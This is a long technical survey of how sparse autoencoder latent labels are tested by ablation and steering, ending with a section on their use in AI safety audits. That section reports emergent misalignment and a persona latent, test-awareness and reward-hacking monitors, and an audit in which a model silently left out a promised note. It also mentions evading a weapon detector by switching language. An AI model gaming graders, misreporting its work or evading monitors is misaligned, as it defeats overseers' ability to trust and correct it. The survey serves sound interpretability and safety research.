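Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) report a more favourable result in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They look for groups of latents that together cause a behaviour, and use them to repair classifiers that rely on the wrong information, such as one that uses gender to predict a person's profession. In their method, SHIFT, a person examines the latents behind the classifier's decisions and removes those that look irrelevant to the task, which makes the classifier generalise better.

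Because a person chose the latents by interpreting them, the improvement is evidence that the interpretations on the whole matched the latents' effects. It doesn't confirm each interpretation, since a few wrong choices among many good ones could do little harm.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, tested how precisely latents can edit one piece of information. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", GPT-2 should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. On average, its log-probability for the correct name is about 3.3 higher than for the wrong one. Earlier research had traced this behavior to particular attention heads, so the team knew that these heads pass on the recipient's name, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first.

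The team built a reference dictionary from prompts where this information was known. Its vector for "the recipient is Mary" is the average activation on such prompts minus the average over all prompts. They then tried to make the same edits with an SAE, changing at most two latents, usually removing one and adding another. An edit succeeded if the model made the same prediction as when they inserted the whole activation from a prompt with the new name or order.

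A dictionary with about 100,000 latents could have a separate latent for every combination of names and order. Edits could then pass this test by overwriting everything at once, so the team also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit replaced.

On both measures, TopK SAEs with three active latents and gated SAEs, another recent design, were competitive with the reference dictionary. SAEs with an ordinary L1 penalty did much worse. An SAE with a frozen random decoder also did much worse than a trained one, as the fully frozen decoder did on RAVEL. The trained directions therefore captured something the model uses.

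The good results came from SAEs trained only on prompts for this task. L1 SAEs trained on general web text, which are closer to the dictionaries people usually label, did worse than L1 SAEs trained on the task. Results also depended on how the team chose latents. One version of the test used whichever active latents brought the activation closest to its target, and the other used the latents whose activity best matched the name or order being edited. The newer SAEs came closest to the reference in the first version, so the latents that best fit a description were not always the best for changing what it describes.

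### Effects through pathways the model does not use

An intervention can also produce an effect that has little to do with how the model normally works. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), an earlier paper led by Makelov, illustrates this with a network of three hidden neurons. The first copies the input but has no connection to the output. The second is always zero, but each unit of activity in it would raise the output by 2. The third copies the input and passes it on to the output. An input of 1 gives activations of (1, 0, 1) and an output of 1, and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5) and an output of 5.

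Suppose we now patch the second run's value into the first run along the direction halfway between the first two neurons. This adds 2 to each of them, giving (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third neuron, which alone determines the output in normal operation, would also give 5. But the patch along the halfway direction works by activating the second neuron, which is normally always inactive.

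One way to detect the problem is to leave out the disconnected part of the direction and patch along the rest. In this example, only the second neuron remains, and the effect disappears because that neuron is zero in both runs.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that patching a misleading direction of this kind in one of GPT-2's MLPs reduced the preference for the correct name by 46.7% on the indirect-object task. Patching the whole MLP did not reduce it (−8% on the same measure). A large gap like this is a warning sign that a direction is misleading, but not proof, because the direction that Makelov's paper considered genuine also had a larger effect than patching the whole activation.

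Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it can also include intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how the directions were trained and evaluated. They still credit the examples with advancing the field.

The dispute matters because this report's definition of use requires a change within the latent's normal range. *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that a patch can activate a dormant pathway even when the edit is no larger than the natural difference between two inputs. Keeping one latent within its normal range therefore doesn't guarantee that the resulting activation is one the model would ever produce.

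SAE latents have some protection, because training discourages decoder directions along which the activations never vary. Such a direction would add reconstruction error unless other latents cancelled it. The tiles Delisle and Tan found cancel each other, so they lack this protection.

### Averages that hide opposite effects

An average effect near zero can mean that a latent does nothing, or that it raises the output on some inputs and lowers it on others. Estimating the average effect by multiplying the latent's average value by the average slope can even get the sign wrong. Suppose a latent has the value 4 on one prompt, where the output's slope along its direction is −1, and is inactive on another, where the slope is +3. Its average value is 2 and the average slope is +1, which suggests that removing it would lower the output by 2 on average. But removing it raises the output by 4 on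 the first prompt and does nothing on the second, an average increase of 2.

Rare latents are especially prone to this error because their values vary so much from prompt to prompt. In the study by Guo and colleagues, the product of the averages had the wrong sign for 4% to 26% of latents, depending on the model.

Their worked example also shows that removing latents can have opposite effects on different prompts even when the gradient estimates have the same sign. Removing the ten latents chosen by the gradient method raised the probability of "Turkish" from 34.9% to 45.7% and of "Arabic" from 44.8% to 51.1%, but lowered "Italian" from 62.2% to 59.3%, although the gradient estimate was positive for all three. Results for individual prompts are therefore worth reporting alongside the average.

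### Components that compensate for a removed latent

Finding no effect is also weaker evidence than it seems, because another part of the model may compensate. The attention heads that Makelov and colleagues studied include three "name movers", which copy the recipient's name to the output, and eight "backup name movers", which can do this if the first three stop working. Suppose a main component adds 3 to the correct answer's score, and a backup adds 3 only when the main one is missing. Removing only the main component leaves the score unchanged, even though it normally adds 3, while removing both lowers the score by 3.

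Latents that carry the same information can hide each other's effects in a similar way. Testing latents in groups helps, but a dictionary has far too many possible groups to try them all.

### Whether the whole reconstruction works

A separate question is whether the reconstruction as a whole preserves what the model needs. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, developed a way to certify this. They replace the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, using only latents that appeared in an earlier sample of text, and use the result to put an upper limit on the original model's loss. Apart from allowances for sampling error, the limit is

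loss of the model with the reconstruction + average change in loss + Δ × share of texts that need other latents

where Δ is the largest possible difference in loss, about 17 bits here. For layer 30 of Llama 3 8B, this comes to 6.21 + 0.92 + 0.05, or about 7.2 bits. The certificate counts as informative if it is below the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens, which is 16.97 bits. That is a low standard. At layer 24 the limit is 10.7 bits and so easily passes, although the model's top prediction is the same with the reconstruction as without it only 47% of the time.

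| Layer of Llama 3 8B | Loss with reconstruction (original: 5.29) | Same top prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.72 | 0.8% |
| 16 | 10.72 | 18.1% |
| 24 | 7.90 | 46.6% |
| 30 | 6.21 | 67.0% |

The reconstructions at layers 4 to 16 could not pass even with unlimited data. Their errors started larger and grew through later layers. The tests also kept only the 64 strongest latents, even when the SAE wasn't designed for that limit, which may have made the reconstructions worse. On GPT-2, the choice of layer mattered much less.

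Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal say that their certificate doesn't cover the meaning or causal role of individual latents. A reconstruction can preserve the model's predictions while containing latents that later layers ignore, and a latent can have a strong effect even in a dictionary that reconstructs badly. Menon and colleagues studied models trained on an arithmetic language. When the models ran on reconstructions from the best SAE design, they produced valid strings 99.9% of the time on average, but changing the latent that tracked the last missing expression had no visible effect.

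## Steering experiments: whether a label predicts the latent's effect on output

An ablation can show that a latent matters without showing that its label describes what it does. To check the label, researchers steer with the latent by adding a multiple of its decoder direction to the activation, then look at how the content of the output changes. If the label "weddings" is accurate, the model should start to write about weddings.

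### What activates a latent and what it promotes

A latent's encoder determines when it is active and its decoder determines what it adds, so the two need not involve the same concept. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a latent in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B that is most active on the word "primary". Strengthening it a little had no relevant effect, but strengthening it a lot made the model continue "She saw a" with "school" over and over. "School" is a likely word after "primary", so the model behaved as if it had just read "primary" instead of writing "primary" itself.

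A latent in layer 22 shows the opposite pattern. It promotes "hair", and steering with it at a suitable strength led the model to write a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. But none of the tokens that activate it most are among the hair words it promotes.

To measure this for many latents, the team projected each decoder direction straight onto the vocabulary, skipping the later layers, and listed the 20 tokens it promotes most. The input score compares this list with the tokens that activate the latent most strongly, taking one token from each of 20 to 100 texts:

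input score = share of the strongest activating tokens that are on the list

The output score tests whether strengthening the latent really makes the model produce a listed token. The team ran the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raised the latent by ten times the value of the most active latent. They then took the listed token that the model ranked highest. If r is its rank, p its probability and V the number of tokens in the vocabulary,

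P = (1 − r/V) × p

output score = P with steering − P without steering

Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so even a rank of 2,560 reduces P by only 1%. The output score is therefore close to the change in the token's probability. The "primary" latent has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005, and the "hair" latent has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81.

Arad and colleagues sampled 100 latents from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, 6,800 in all. Few had both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero in the first half of the layers, and the pattern reversed in the last third. Both scores were low in the layers between. Even latents that scored high on both often promoted a word that commonly appears with the one they detect. For example, a latent for "contact" made the model write "lenses",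 and one for "enter" made it write "into".

Neither score uses a label, so these results don't measure the share of labels that fail. A latent with a low input score can still be readable, since its activating texts may have a clear theme that differs from what it promotes.

### Choosing latents by their effect

Selecting latents by output score makes steering work better. Keeping only latents with output scores of at least 0.9 raised the average number of listed tokens in a short generated text from about 0.5 or 0.6 to between 1.1 and 1.4. This result is partly circular, because the selection and the test use the same 20 tokens.

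AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, is more independent. It pairs each latent with a concept, and a language model rates the steered text from 0 to 2 on whether it contains the concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the whole score zero. These are Arad and colleagues' results for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B:

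| Latents kept | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The two- to threefold improvement reported in the paper's abstract is relative to the scores of 0.191 and 0.140 that AxBench reported for SAEs. The gain over the paper's own run without selection is 86% in layer 20 and 21% in layer 31. Asking for the concept in the prompt scores about 1.07 in both layers. Selection also leaves some concepts without a usable latent, and the averages don't count those as failures.

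### Labels written from the output

If labels based on activating text miss the effect, one remedy is to write them from the effect instead. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared three sources of labels:

- activating texts, as in the standard pipeline
- vocabulary projection, the tokens that the decoder direction most promotes and suppresses
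- token change, the tokens whose scores change most when the latent is forced to a high value on 32 random prompts.

GPT-4o mini turned each kind of evidence into a label. For the input test, another model wrote five sentences that should activate the latent if the label was correct and five that should not. The label passed if average activation was higher on the first five. The test is lenient, since a label that is much too broad could pass.

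For the output test, the team steered the model on open-ended prompts such as "I think", separately using the labelled latent and two random ones. They adjusted the steering strengths so that each latent changed the model's predictions by a similar amount. A judge then chose which of the three sets of texts matched the label, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

Labels from activating texts generally did better on the input test, while labels from vocabulary projection and token change did better on the output test. For latents in Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, the judge picked the right set of texts out of three 49% of the time with labels from activating texts, 57% with vocabulary projection and 55% with token change. If the judge guessed whenever it didn't recognise the right set, it recognised the set for about 24% of the latents with labels from activating texts and 35%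 with labels from vocabulary projection. So a label from activating texts carries some information about a latent's effect on output, but usually not enough to pick that effect out of three.

Combining the sources worked best. Labels based on activating texts and either kind of output evidence passed the input test 67% of the time, about 10 points more than labels based on activating texts alone. The best combinations reached about 66% on the output test. For MLP latents, the best results were only 45% to 50%, possibly because each MLP changes the residual stream gradually and is harder to steer.

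One latent is active on sentences about business and financial competition, and it promotes the concept of war. Its two labels together suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither label conveys alone. The team also compared input labels, from activating texts, with output labels, from vocabulary projection, by hand for 100 latents, using only labels that had passed both tests. The two labels were similar in 41% of cases, described different but complementary aspects in 23%, and had no clear relation in 13%. In the remaining 23%, the output label was a broader version of the input label.

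Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues found that several standard label scores based on activating text correlated negatively with a score based on interventions. Arad and colleagues describe that correlation as weak.

### Whether more readable dictionaries steer better

Wang, Hu and colleagues compared whole dictionaries in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025). They trained 90 SAEs, one for every combination of three models (Gemma 2 2B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 2 9B), five designs (ReLU, gated, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU) and six sparsity levels, from about 50 to 820 active latents per token. Each SAE had about 16,000 latents. They scored each SAE on average auto-interpretability across 1,000 latents and on average AxBench steering performance across 100 of those latents.

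They measured agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Across the 4,005 pairs of SAEs, tau was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Excluding ties, the more readable SAE in a pair also steered better about 65% of the time. Tau was highest in the sparsest dictionaries, at 0.54 with 50 active latents, and slightly negative in the two least sparse groups. Within groups of equal sparsity, it averaged 0.17, with an interval that included zero, so differences in sparsity may explain part of the overall correlation.

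The team then selected latents by how much strengthening them changed the model's confidence, measured as the average log-probability of its top few next tokens. This measure doesn't depend on which tokens those are, so it selects for the size of an effect regardless of its content. The table gives the average steering scores.

| Latents used | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
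| All | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The paper reports an average improvement of 52.5% over selection by output score, but the averages in the table imply about 30%. The researchers also tried several groups of latents for each SAE and kept the group that steered best, which may account for some of the gain.

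After this selection, tau fell to −0.07 (interval −0.20 to 0.07). Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the latents that steer most effectively. But this second tau measures how interpretability relates to the percentage by which selection raised the steering score, not to the score itself.

Suppose selection raises one SAE's steering score from 0.10 to 0.30 and a more readable SAE's from 0.20 to 0.40. The more readable SAE steers better before and after selection, but its gain is 100% instead of 200%. Readability can therefore have a near-zero correlation with the gain and still correlate positively with steering among the selected latents.

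Neither correlation can show whether a readable latent is more likely to steer than an unreadable one in the same dictionary. Suppose one dictionary of 100 latents has 60 that are readable and 20 that steer, and another of the same size has 70 that are readable and 30 that steer. The more readable dictionary has more latents that steer, yet every latent that steers could be unreadable, since the dictionaries contain 40 and 30 unreadable latents. Conversely, if both dictionaries had 30 latents that steer, readability and steering would be unrelated across the dictionaries, even if all 30 in each were readable. Researchers would have to compare latents within each dictionary to find out.

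### Labels for both ends of a latent

In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote two labels for each latent they studied, one for what activates it and one for what it promotes. An AI agent tested and revised both labels over up to ten rounds. The input label had to be right on at least 80% of texts that should activate the latent and at least 80% of closely related texts that should not. The output label had to cover most of the increase in token scores after an intervention, with a penalty for covering tokens whose scores fell.

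The team sampled 250 latents from five layers of Gemma 2 2B, and 215 had both an input label and an output label that passed. A language model then classified the relation between the two labels, and the team reviewed its decisions.

| Relation | Share | Example: activating text | Example: promoted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same concept | 29.3% | Construction materials | "mortar", "limestone", "blocks" |
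| Different but connected concepts | 63.7% | Tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai", "Puglia" |
| No established connection | 7.0% | "progress" and related forms | "whilst", "enquiry" |

For 70.7% of these latents, the input label doesn't name the concept that the latent promotes. Not all of those labels are misleading, since someone who expected a tourism latent to promote holiday destinations would be right. Other effects are harder to guess from the label. For example, one latent is active on "alone" and promotes "horrible", "disgusting" and "cruel".

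The boundaries between the groups are also uncertain. Two researchers independently classified 40 latents and chose the same relation for 70% of them. The agent could change the prompts and the intervention strength when a label failed, so the output labels describe effects under conditions the agent chose after some searching.

The two-ended labels helped to choose latents for steering. On 500 AxBench pairs in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, a language model used the labels to judge which latents would steer well. Averaged over different numbers of latents kept, its choices scored 23% higher than no selection and 30.5% higher than selection by output score. Selection by output score therefore did slightly worse than no selection, so the gains that Arad and colleagues found on the 9B model may not carry over to other settings.

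### Whether the effect stays the same across contexts

Even a label based on a latent's effect assumes that the effect is stable enough to describe. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested that assumption by removing a latent in up to 64 contexts where it was active and recording the change in the score of every possible next token. Removal stays closer to the model's normal operation than steering at ten times the usual value. They treated the changes in each context as a vector and used the average cosine similarity between pairs of vectors to measure how consistent the effect's direction was.

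The team studied three SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, each with about 65,000 latents, and compared two groups of latents. One group came from RAVEL and helps change which country the model assigns to a city. The other came from tasks that depend on the prompt, such as copying a word from earlier in a random sequence, applying rules about invented categories, or translating words after a few examples.

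Consistent directions were rare in both groups. Among the 10,632 RAVEL latents with enough data, only 25 (0.2%) had effects that shared a single direction. Between 14% and 36%, depending on the SAE, had effects with some simpler structure, usually spread over several directions. Of the 239 latents selected for the prompt-dependent tasks, counting a latent once for each task it was selected for, only three had effects that shared a single direction. The method found no definable pattern for 159 of them, and another 74 had diffuse effects.

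We would expect this from a latent that helps with copying. It should make "apple" more likely in one prompt and "car" more likely in another, so its function stays the same even though the tokens it affects change. The context-binding latents described earlier pose a similar problem for any label that names a topic.

However, the measure is strict because it covers the whole vocabulary. Suppose removing a latent always lowers the score of "France" by 1 and changes the scores of other tokens by a vector of length 2 that points in an unrelated direction each time. The cosine between any two effects is then 1/(1² + 2²), or 0.2. The method would not find a single shared direction, even though the label "France" would correctly predict part of the effect every time.

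### When AI agents choose latents by activation

Picking a latent by its label amounts to picking it by what activates it. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a task that shows how well this works for steering. Ten agents searched dictionaries of 131,072 latents in Gemma 2 9B for the latent that best represented each of 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text, job advertisements or clinical symptoms. They could write test sentences and see which latents were active, but could not try steering before submitting a choice.

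The benchmark scored how well each latent separated texts about the concept from other texts, including confusing ones such as an English text about Portuguese. A score of 0 is chance and 100 is perfect separation. For steering, a judge rated from 0 to 4 how strongly the output expressed the concept. The steering score was the improvement over both the unsteered model and a random direction, as a percentage of the full 4 points.

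| Chosen by | Separation | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 98.9 | 57.8 |
| Agent with the best separation (Kimi K3) | 92.9 | 30.3 |
| Agent with the best steering (Grok 4.6) | 90.1 | 31.5 |

The best agents came close to the experts on separation but achieved only about half the experts' steering score. Even the experts' latents, which had almost perfect separation, raised the judge's rating by only 2.3 points out of 4 on average.

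Tan and colleagues illustrate the gap between detection and steering with Portuguese, where the latents chosen by four agents had no effect on the language of the output in the six prompts shown. But these latents were also poor detectors. The one chosen by Claude Opus 5 had a separation score of 42 and was more active on an English test sentence than on its Portuguese equivalent. The other three were inactive on a Portuguese passage about rain and active on an English warranty statement. The latents with separation scores above 90 all steered well, with steering scores between 84 and 89. Because detection and steering went together for Portuguese, the averages over all 20 concepts are better evidence of a gap.

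Steering can also reveal that a label was wrong about what the latent detects. An agent running on GLM-5.2 chose a latent for clinical symptoms even though it was strongly active on a patient's medical history that mentioned none, which the agent dismissed as negligible. When the researchers steered with the latent, the model answered a request to introduce itself with a rambling medical history. The latent seems to track the format of clinical documents, which fits the steering effect better than the agent's label does.

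### Why a failure to steer does not show disuse

A latent can detect something without making the model output it. The "primary" latent barely passes on output score, yet "school" is a sensible effect for a latent that carries the identity of the last word to later layers. Arad and colleagues suggest that latents in the middle layers may have low input and output scores because they mainly feed other computations.

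A neutral prompt can also hide an effect that depends on something else in the text. Suppose later layers compute the score of "Paris" as 4ab, where a is the value of a latent for France and b is the value of a latent for questions about capitals. On the neutral prompt "In my experience,", b is 0, so increasing a doesn't change the score. On "The capital of France is", a and b are both 1, so removing the France latent lowers the score by 4. A steering test on the neutral prompt would find no effect, although the model uses the latent whenever it predicts the capital of France.

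Hoang and colleagues found groups of latents that clearly contribute to a task, even though almost none of their members pushes the output in a fixed direction. In one task, the model had to identify a set of trigger words in a random list and give the label that earlier examples had paired with that set. Removing nine selected TopK latents together cut accuracy from 100% to 18%, while removing nine others with similar activity left it at 94% on average. Removing the selected latents lowered accuracy more than removing the matched ones in all 12 combinations of task and SAE, though the difference was small for copying with a ReLU SAE, where accuracy was 96% without the selected latents and 98% without the matched ones. The test doesn't show that every latent in a group is necessary.

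This defence supports the claim that the model uses a latent, but not the claim that its label describes the effect. It can also be made to fit almost any result, because a connection such as "primary" to "school" is easy to supply after seeing the output. Liu and colleagues' descriptions of how the two ends connect have this weakness, since the agent could see the promoted tokens when it wrote them. A stricter test fixes the prediction before anyone steers the model, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues' output test does. Labels from activating texts passed that test only somewhat more often than chance.

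## Labelled latents as evidence in applied safety work

Safety researchers use labelled latents to support claims about particular models, such as that fine-tuning has given a model a malicious persona, or that a model behaves well because it detects that it is being tested. A wrong label matters more here than in a survey of a whole dictionary, because a developer may act on it. In the best-supported case so far, the researchers chose the latents by their effects and labelled them afterwards.

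### Persona latents in GPT-4o

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow kind of bad answer can make it malicious in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. After training on 6,000 examples of wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause using an SAE with 2.1 million latents, trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o.

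The team ran 44 prompts, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world, through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. They ranked the latents by how much their average activity rose across nine misaligned models and kept the top 1,000. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each one and kept the ten that made it most misaligned without making more than 10% of its answers incoherent. They interpreted the latents only after this selection, mainly from the texts that activated them most.

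The strongest was latent 10, which they labelled "toxic persona". Its top-activating texts are mostly toxic speech by morally questionable characters, and steering with it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil villain. Steering the other way suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. This is a useful check because it involves different models with a different starting behavior.

Choosing latents by effect also turned up some that a search for labels about malice or deception would probably have missed. Three of the ten are labelled "conflict in fiction", "misc. fiction/narration" and "first person narrative".

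The change in latent 10's activity also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones, across all the kinds of training data in the comparison. On its own, this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the latent was found by searching through 2.1 million. Suppose there were nine models of each kind, and latents changed for reasons unrelated to misalignment. A given latent would rank all nine misaligned models above all nine aligned ones with a probability of 1 in 48,620, so about 43 of the 2.1 million would separate them perfectly by chance. Steering with latent 10 changes the behavior, which distinguishes it from such chance matches.

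The team also trained models on mixtures of correct and incorrect answers. Latent 10's activity rose substantially when only 5% of the answers were incorrect, although the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misalignment appeared at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The team suggests that such latents could give early warning of problems that ordinary tests miss. But a warning at 5% would also flag models that had done nothing wrong in the tests, so it would need evidence that these models misbehave elsewhere. Another model, which had learned to cheat on coding tasks, provides some evidence of this. It also scored 0% on the main test and had a more active latent 10, and further tests found that it engaged in deception and undermined oversight more often.

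### How well the persona label fits

Calling a latent a "persona" implies a character with consistent traits, which is a stronger claim than saying the latent promotes malicious answers. Latent 10 is strongly active on jailbreaks that tell the model to play a role, which is some evidence for the stronger claim. Further evidence comes from a different model and doesn't depend on an SAE. When the team rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for bad answers, the model's written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona or a character called "AntiGPT".

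The latents also have different effects, in ways that fit their labels fairly well. Steering with the toxic persona latent produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while steering with a latent for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. If steering simply damaged the model, we would expect both latents to cause similar problems. Similarly, a latent for sarcasm in fiction was more active in models trained on obviously wrong advice than in those trained on subtly wrong advice, and the models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers. That comparison used one training run per dataset.

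The evidence that latent 10 is a unit is much weaker. Each fine-tuned model had its own mix of bad behavior, and none of these mixes matched the effect of any single latent. The decoder directions of the main persona latents are more alike than those of random latents, so the SAE may have divided one broader region among several of them. The team used the strongest steering that kept incoherence at or below 10%, which may take the activations outside their normal range. The steering results show that latent 10's direction can control misalignment, but they don't measure how much of a model's ordinary misbehavior depends on it.

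Wang and colleagues describe their study as a relatively easy audit. They already knew what the bad behavior was, a language model could grade it, and a short fine-tuning run on narrow data was likely to leave an obvious trace. They also tried the first step without the misalignment prompts, comparing latent activity only on the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100. However, the next step measures which latents cause the bad behavior, so that behavior had to be known in advance.

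### Evaluation awareness in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on capabilities and safety tests, with each major model. A recurring worry in these cards is that a model may behave well only because it recognizes a test. Behavior alone can't show whether this is happening, so Anthropic's researchers also look for internal signs that the model has recognized the test.

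The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* of September 2025 is an early example. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Anthropic found that the model became more aware of evaluations during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. SAE latents related to evaluations, including one labelled "AI safety", activated more often over the same period. The researchers then steered along such latents. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review on the forum LessWrong, reports a misalignment rate of 0% in the ordinary test and 8% after the researchers subtracted a vector for evaluation awareness.

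We would expect a rise like this if the label were right, but it could have other causes. Any large enough change to the activations might weaken a model's safety training. Researchers can test for this by applying changes of the same size along random latents. If the rate stays near 0%, the direction of the change matters, but if it rises to 6% or 7%, the original result provides little evidence about evaluation awareness.

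However, random latents can't rule out a rival label. In its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic listed SAE latents among several "practical tools" for investigating behavior. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic reported that inhibiting representations of evaluation awareness modestly increased some misaligned behavior, especially cooperation with misuse. It suggested that the model may be more willing to help with misuse when it thinks a situation is real. Alternatively, thinking about whether it is being tested may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would think about this in real use too.

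The two explanations lead to different predictions about realistic requests. Suppose a model helps with 2% of harmful requests in obviously artificial tests and 8% in realistic ones, and suppressing the latent raises the rate in artificial tests to 8%. If the latent only represents "this is a test", the rate in realistic tests should stay at about 8%, because the model already treated those requests as real. If the latent helps the model recognise misuse, that rate should rise too. The latent could have excellent activating examples under either explanation, since tests of misuse contain both artificial scenarios and harmful requests.

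Anthropic also uses latents to decide which transcripts people should read. *Turn-Averaged Sparse Autoencoders*, by Der, Kamath and Thompson, describes the usual procedure as finding transcripts with worrying behavior and then looking at which latents are active in them. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, Anthropic instead used latents to find the transcripts. *Section 4b*, a set of third-party notes on that model's card, describes an automated pipeline that monitored samples of training transcripts for latents related to reward hacking, deception, evaluation awareness and distress. According to companion notes, *White-Box Interpretability*, the pipeline flagged transcripts in which a latent's activity reached the 99th percentile. These included episodes of strategic manipulation and of rule-breaking accompanied by signs of guilt.

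A flag of this kind is only a reason to read the transcript. If the percentile refers to all the transcripts sampled, each latent flags 1% of them even when the model behaves perfectly. A pipeline that monitored 50 independently varying latents would flag about 40% of transcripts for at least one. Confirmation has to come from the transcript itself. When a model bypasses a security control, a reader can see it do so, and the label has only helped to find the episode. The transcript confirms less for a label like "guilt and shame", because it shows that the model broke a rule but not that anything like guilt affected what it did.

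Steering is more informative here. The same notes report that steering Mythos Preview with vectors for positive emotions increased destructive actions, while vectors for negative emotions reduced them. These vectors came from a separate method, so the result doesn't validate the SAE labels. But it suggests that a researcher who saw a negative emotion active during a destructive action, and concluded that the emotion was driving it, could have the effect backwards.

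By July 2026, Anthropic was using a different tool for much of this work. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports on natural language autoencoders, which turn the activations at each token into a short description without a dictionary of latents. In one case, the model was auditing expenses and noticed that two rules counted the same receipt twice. It wrote that it would include both charges and note the overlap. The descriptions at those tokens included "maybe the grader is lenient", although nobody had mentioned a grader. The model's final report gave the double-counted total without any note.

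The missing note fits the description, but a model might also leave out a note through carelessness. Anthropic had people review the recurring themes in these findings, which came from an earlier snapshot of the model. To test the explanation itself, researchers could suppress whatever the description refers to and see whether the note returns. Researchers therefore still need an intervention when they replace a latent's label with a sentence for each token.

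Regulation has so far had little to do with the use of labelled latents in safety work. Anthropic says its compliance framework covers rules including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. But the card describes its study of internals as a safeguard against a model clever enough to fool behavioral tests, and doesn't say that either text requires it.

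### Plain classifiers and mistaken labels

If latents correspond to the concepts a model uses, they should make good detectors, particularly when there are few training examples. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. For each task, they trained a simple classifier on the 16 or 128 latents in Gemma 2 9B whose average activity differed most between the two classes. They compared these classifiers with five standard methods, including logistic regression, applied directly to the model's activations.

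To keep the comparison fair, the team imagined a researcher who tries every available method and keeps the one that does best on validation data. They then tested whether adding SAE classifiers to the options would improve this researcher's results on fresh test data. With plenty of balanced data, the researcher would pick an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would fall slightly. Adding SAE classifiers gave no meaningful advantage when data was scarce or unbalanced. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, they also failed to help when some training labels were wrong, and they often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts.

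A weak baseline can make SAE classifiers look more useful than they are. On 60 of the tasks, SAE classifiers that used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text won 19.6% of the time against methods that used only the last token. The figure fell to 8.7% when the comparison added a baseline that also used the whole text.

The study also shows several ways that labels can mislead someone who uses them to choose latents. Each AUROC in the table is for a single latent, and random guessing would score 0.5.

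| Task | AUROC | Automatic label | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection with Italy | 0.989 | Names of researchers and scientific authors | The latent tracks Italian concepts, so the label is wrong |
| Headline from Obama's presidency | 0.782 | Strings of numbers, often with mathematical notation | The label has no sensible connection with the task |
| Sentence mentions a living room | 0.99 | Mentions of living rooms | The latent fails in French, where AUROC drops to 0.64 |

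The living-room latent is the most worrying of the three for safety work because both its label and its test score look excellent. The team translated "living room" into 15 languages and found that the latent was more active on the English phrase than on any translation, and inactive on the French one. A latent for requests to build a weapon could have the same gap, and an attacker could evade it by finding a language in which it stays inactive.

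Another latent separated human writing from ChatGPT's with an AUROC of 0.82, but seemed to respond mainly to periods. In that dataset, the AI texts more often ended in a period and the human ones in a space. The latent revealed this flaw in the data, but the team also found it by looking at the tokens that a logistic regression responded to most.

Labels were still somewhat useful. For three tasks with unfamiliar test texts, a language model ranked eight latents by how relevant their labels sounded. Keeping only the top-ranked latent raised AUROC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, while the third seemed to need all eight. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a latent for ungrammatical text helped reveal that many of the dataset's answers were wrong. On those sentences, the latent did considerably better than logistic regression, perhaps because a single-latent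 classifier is too simple to learn the errors.

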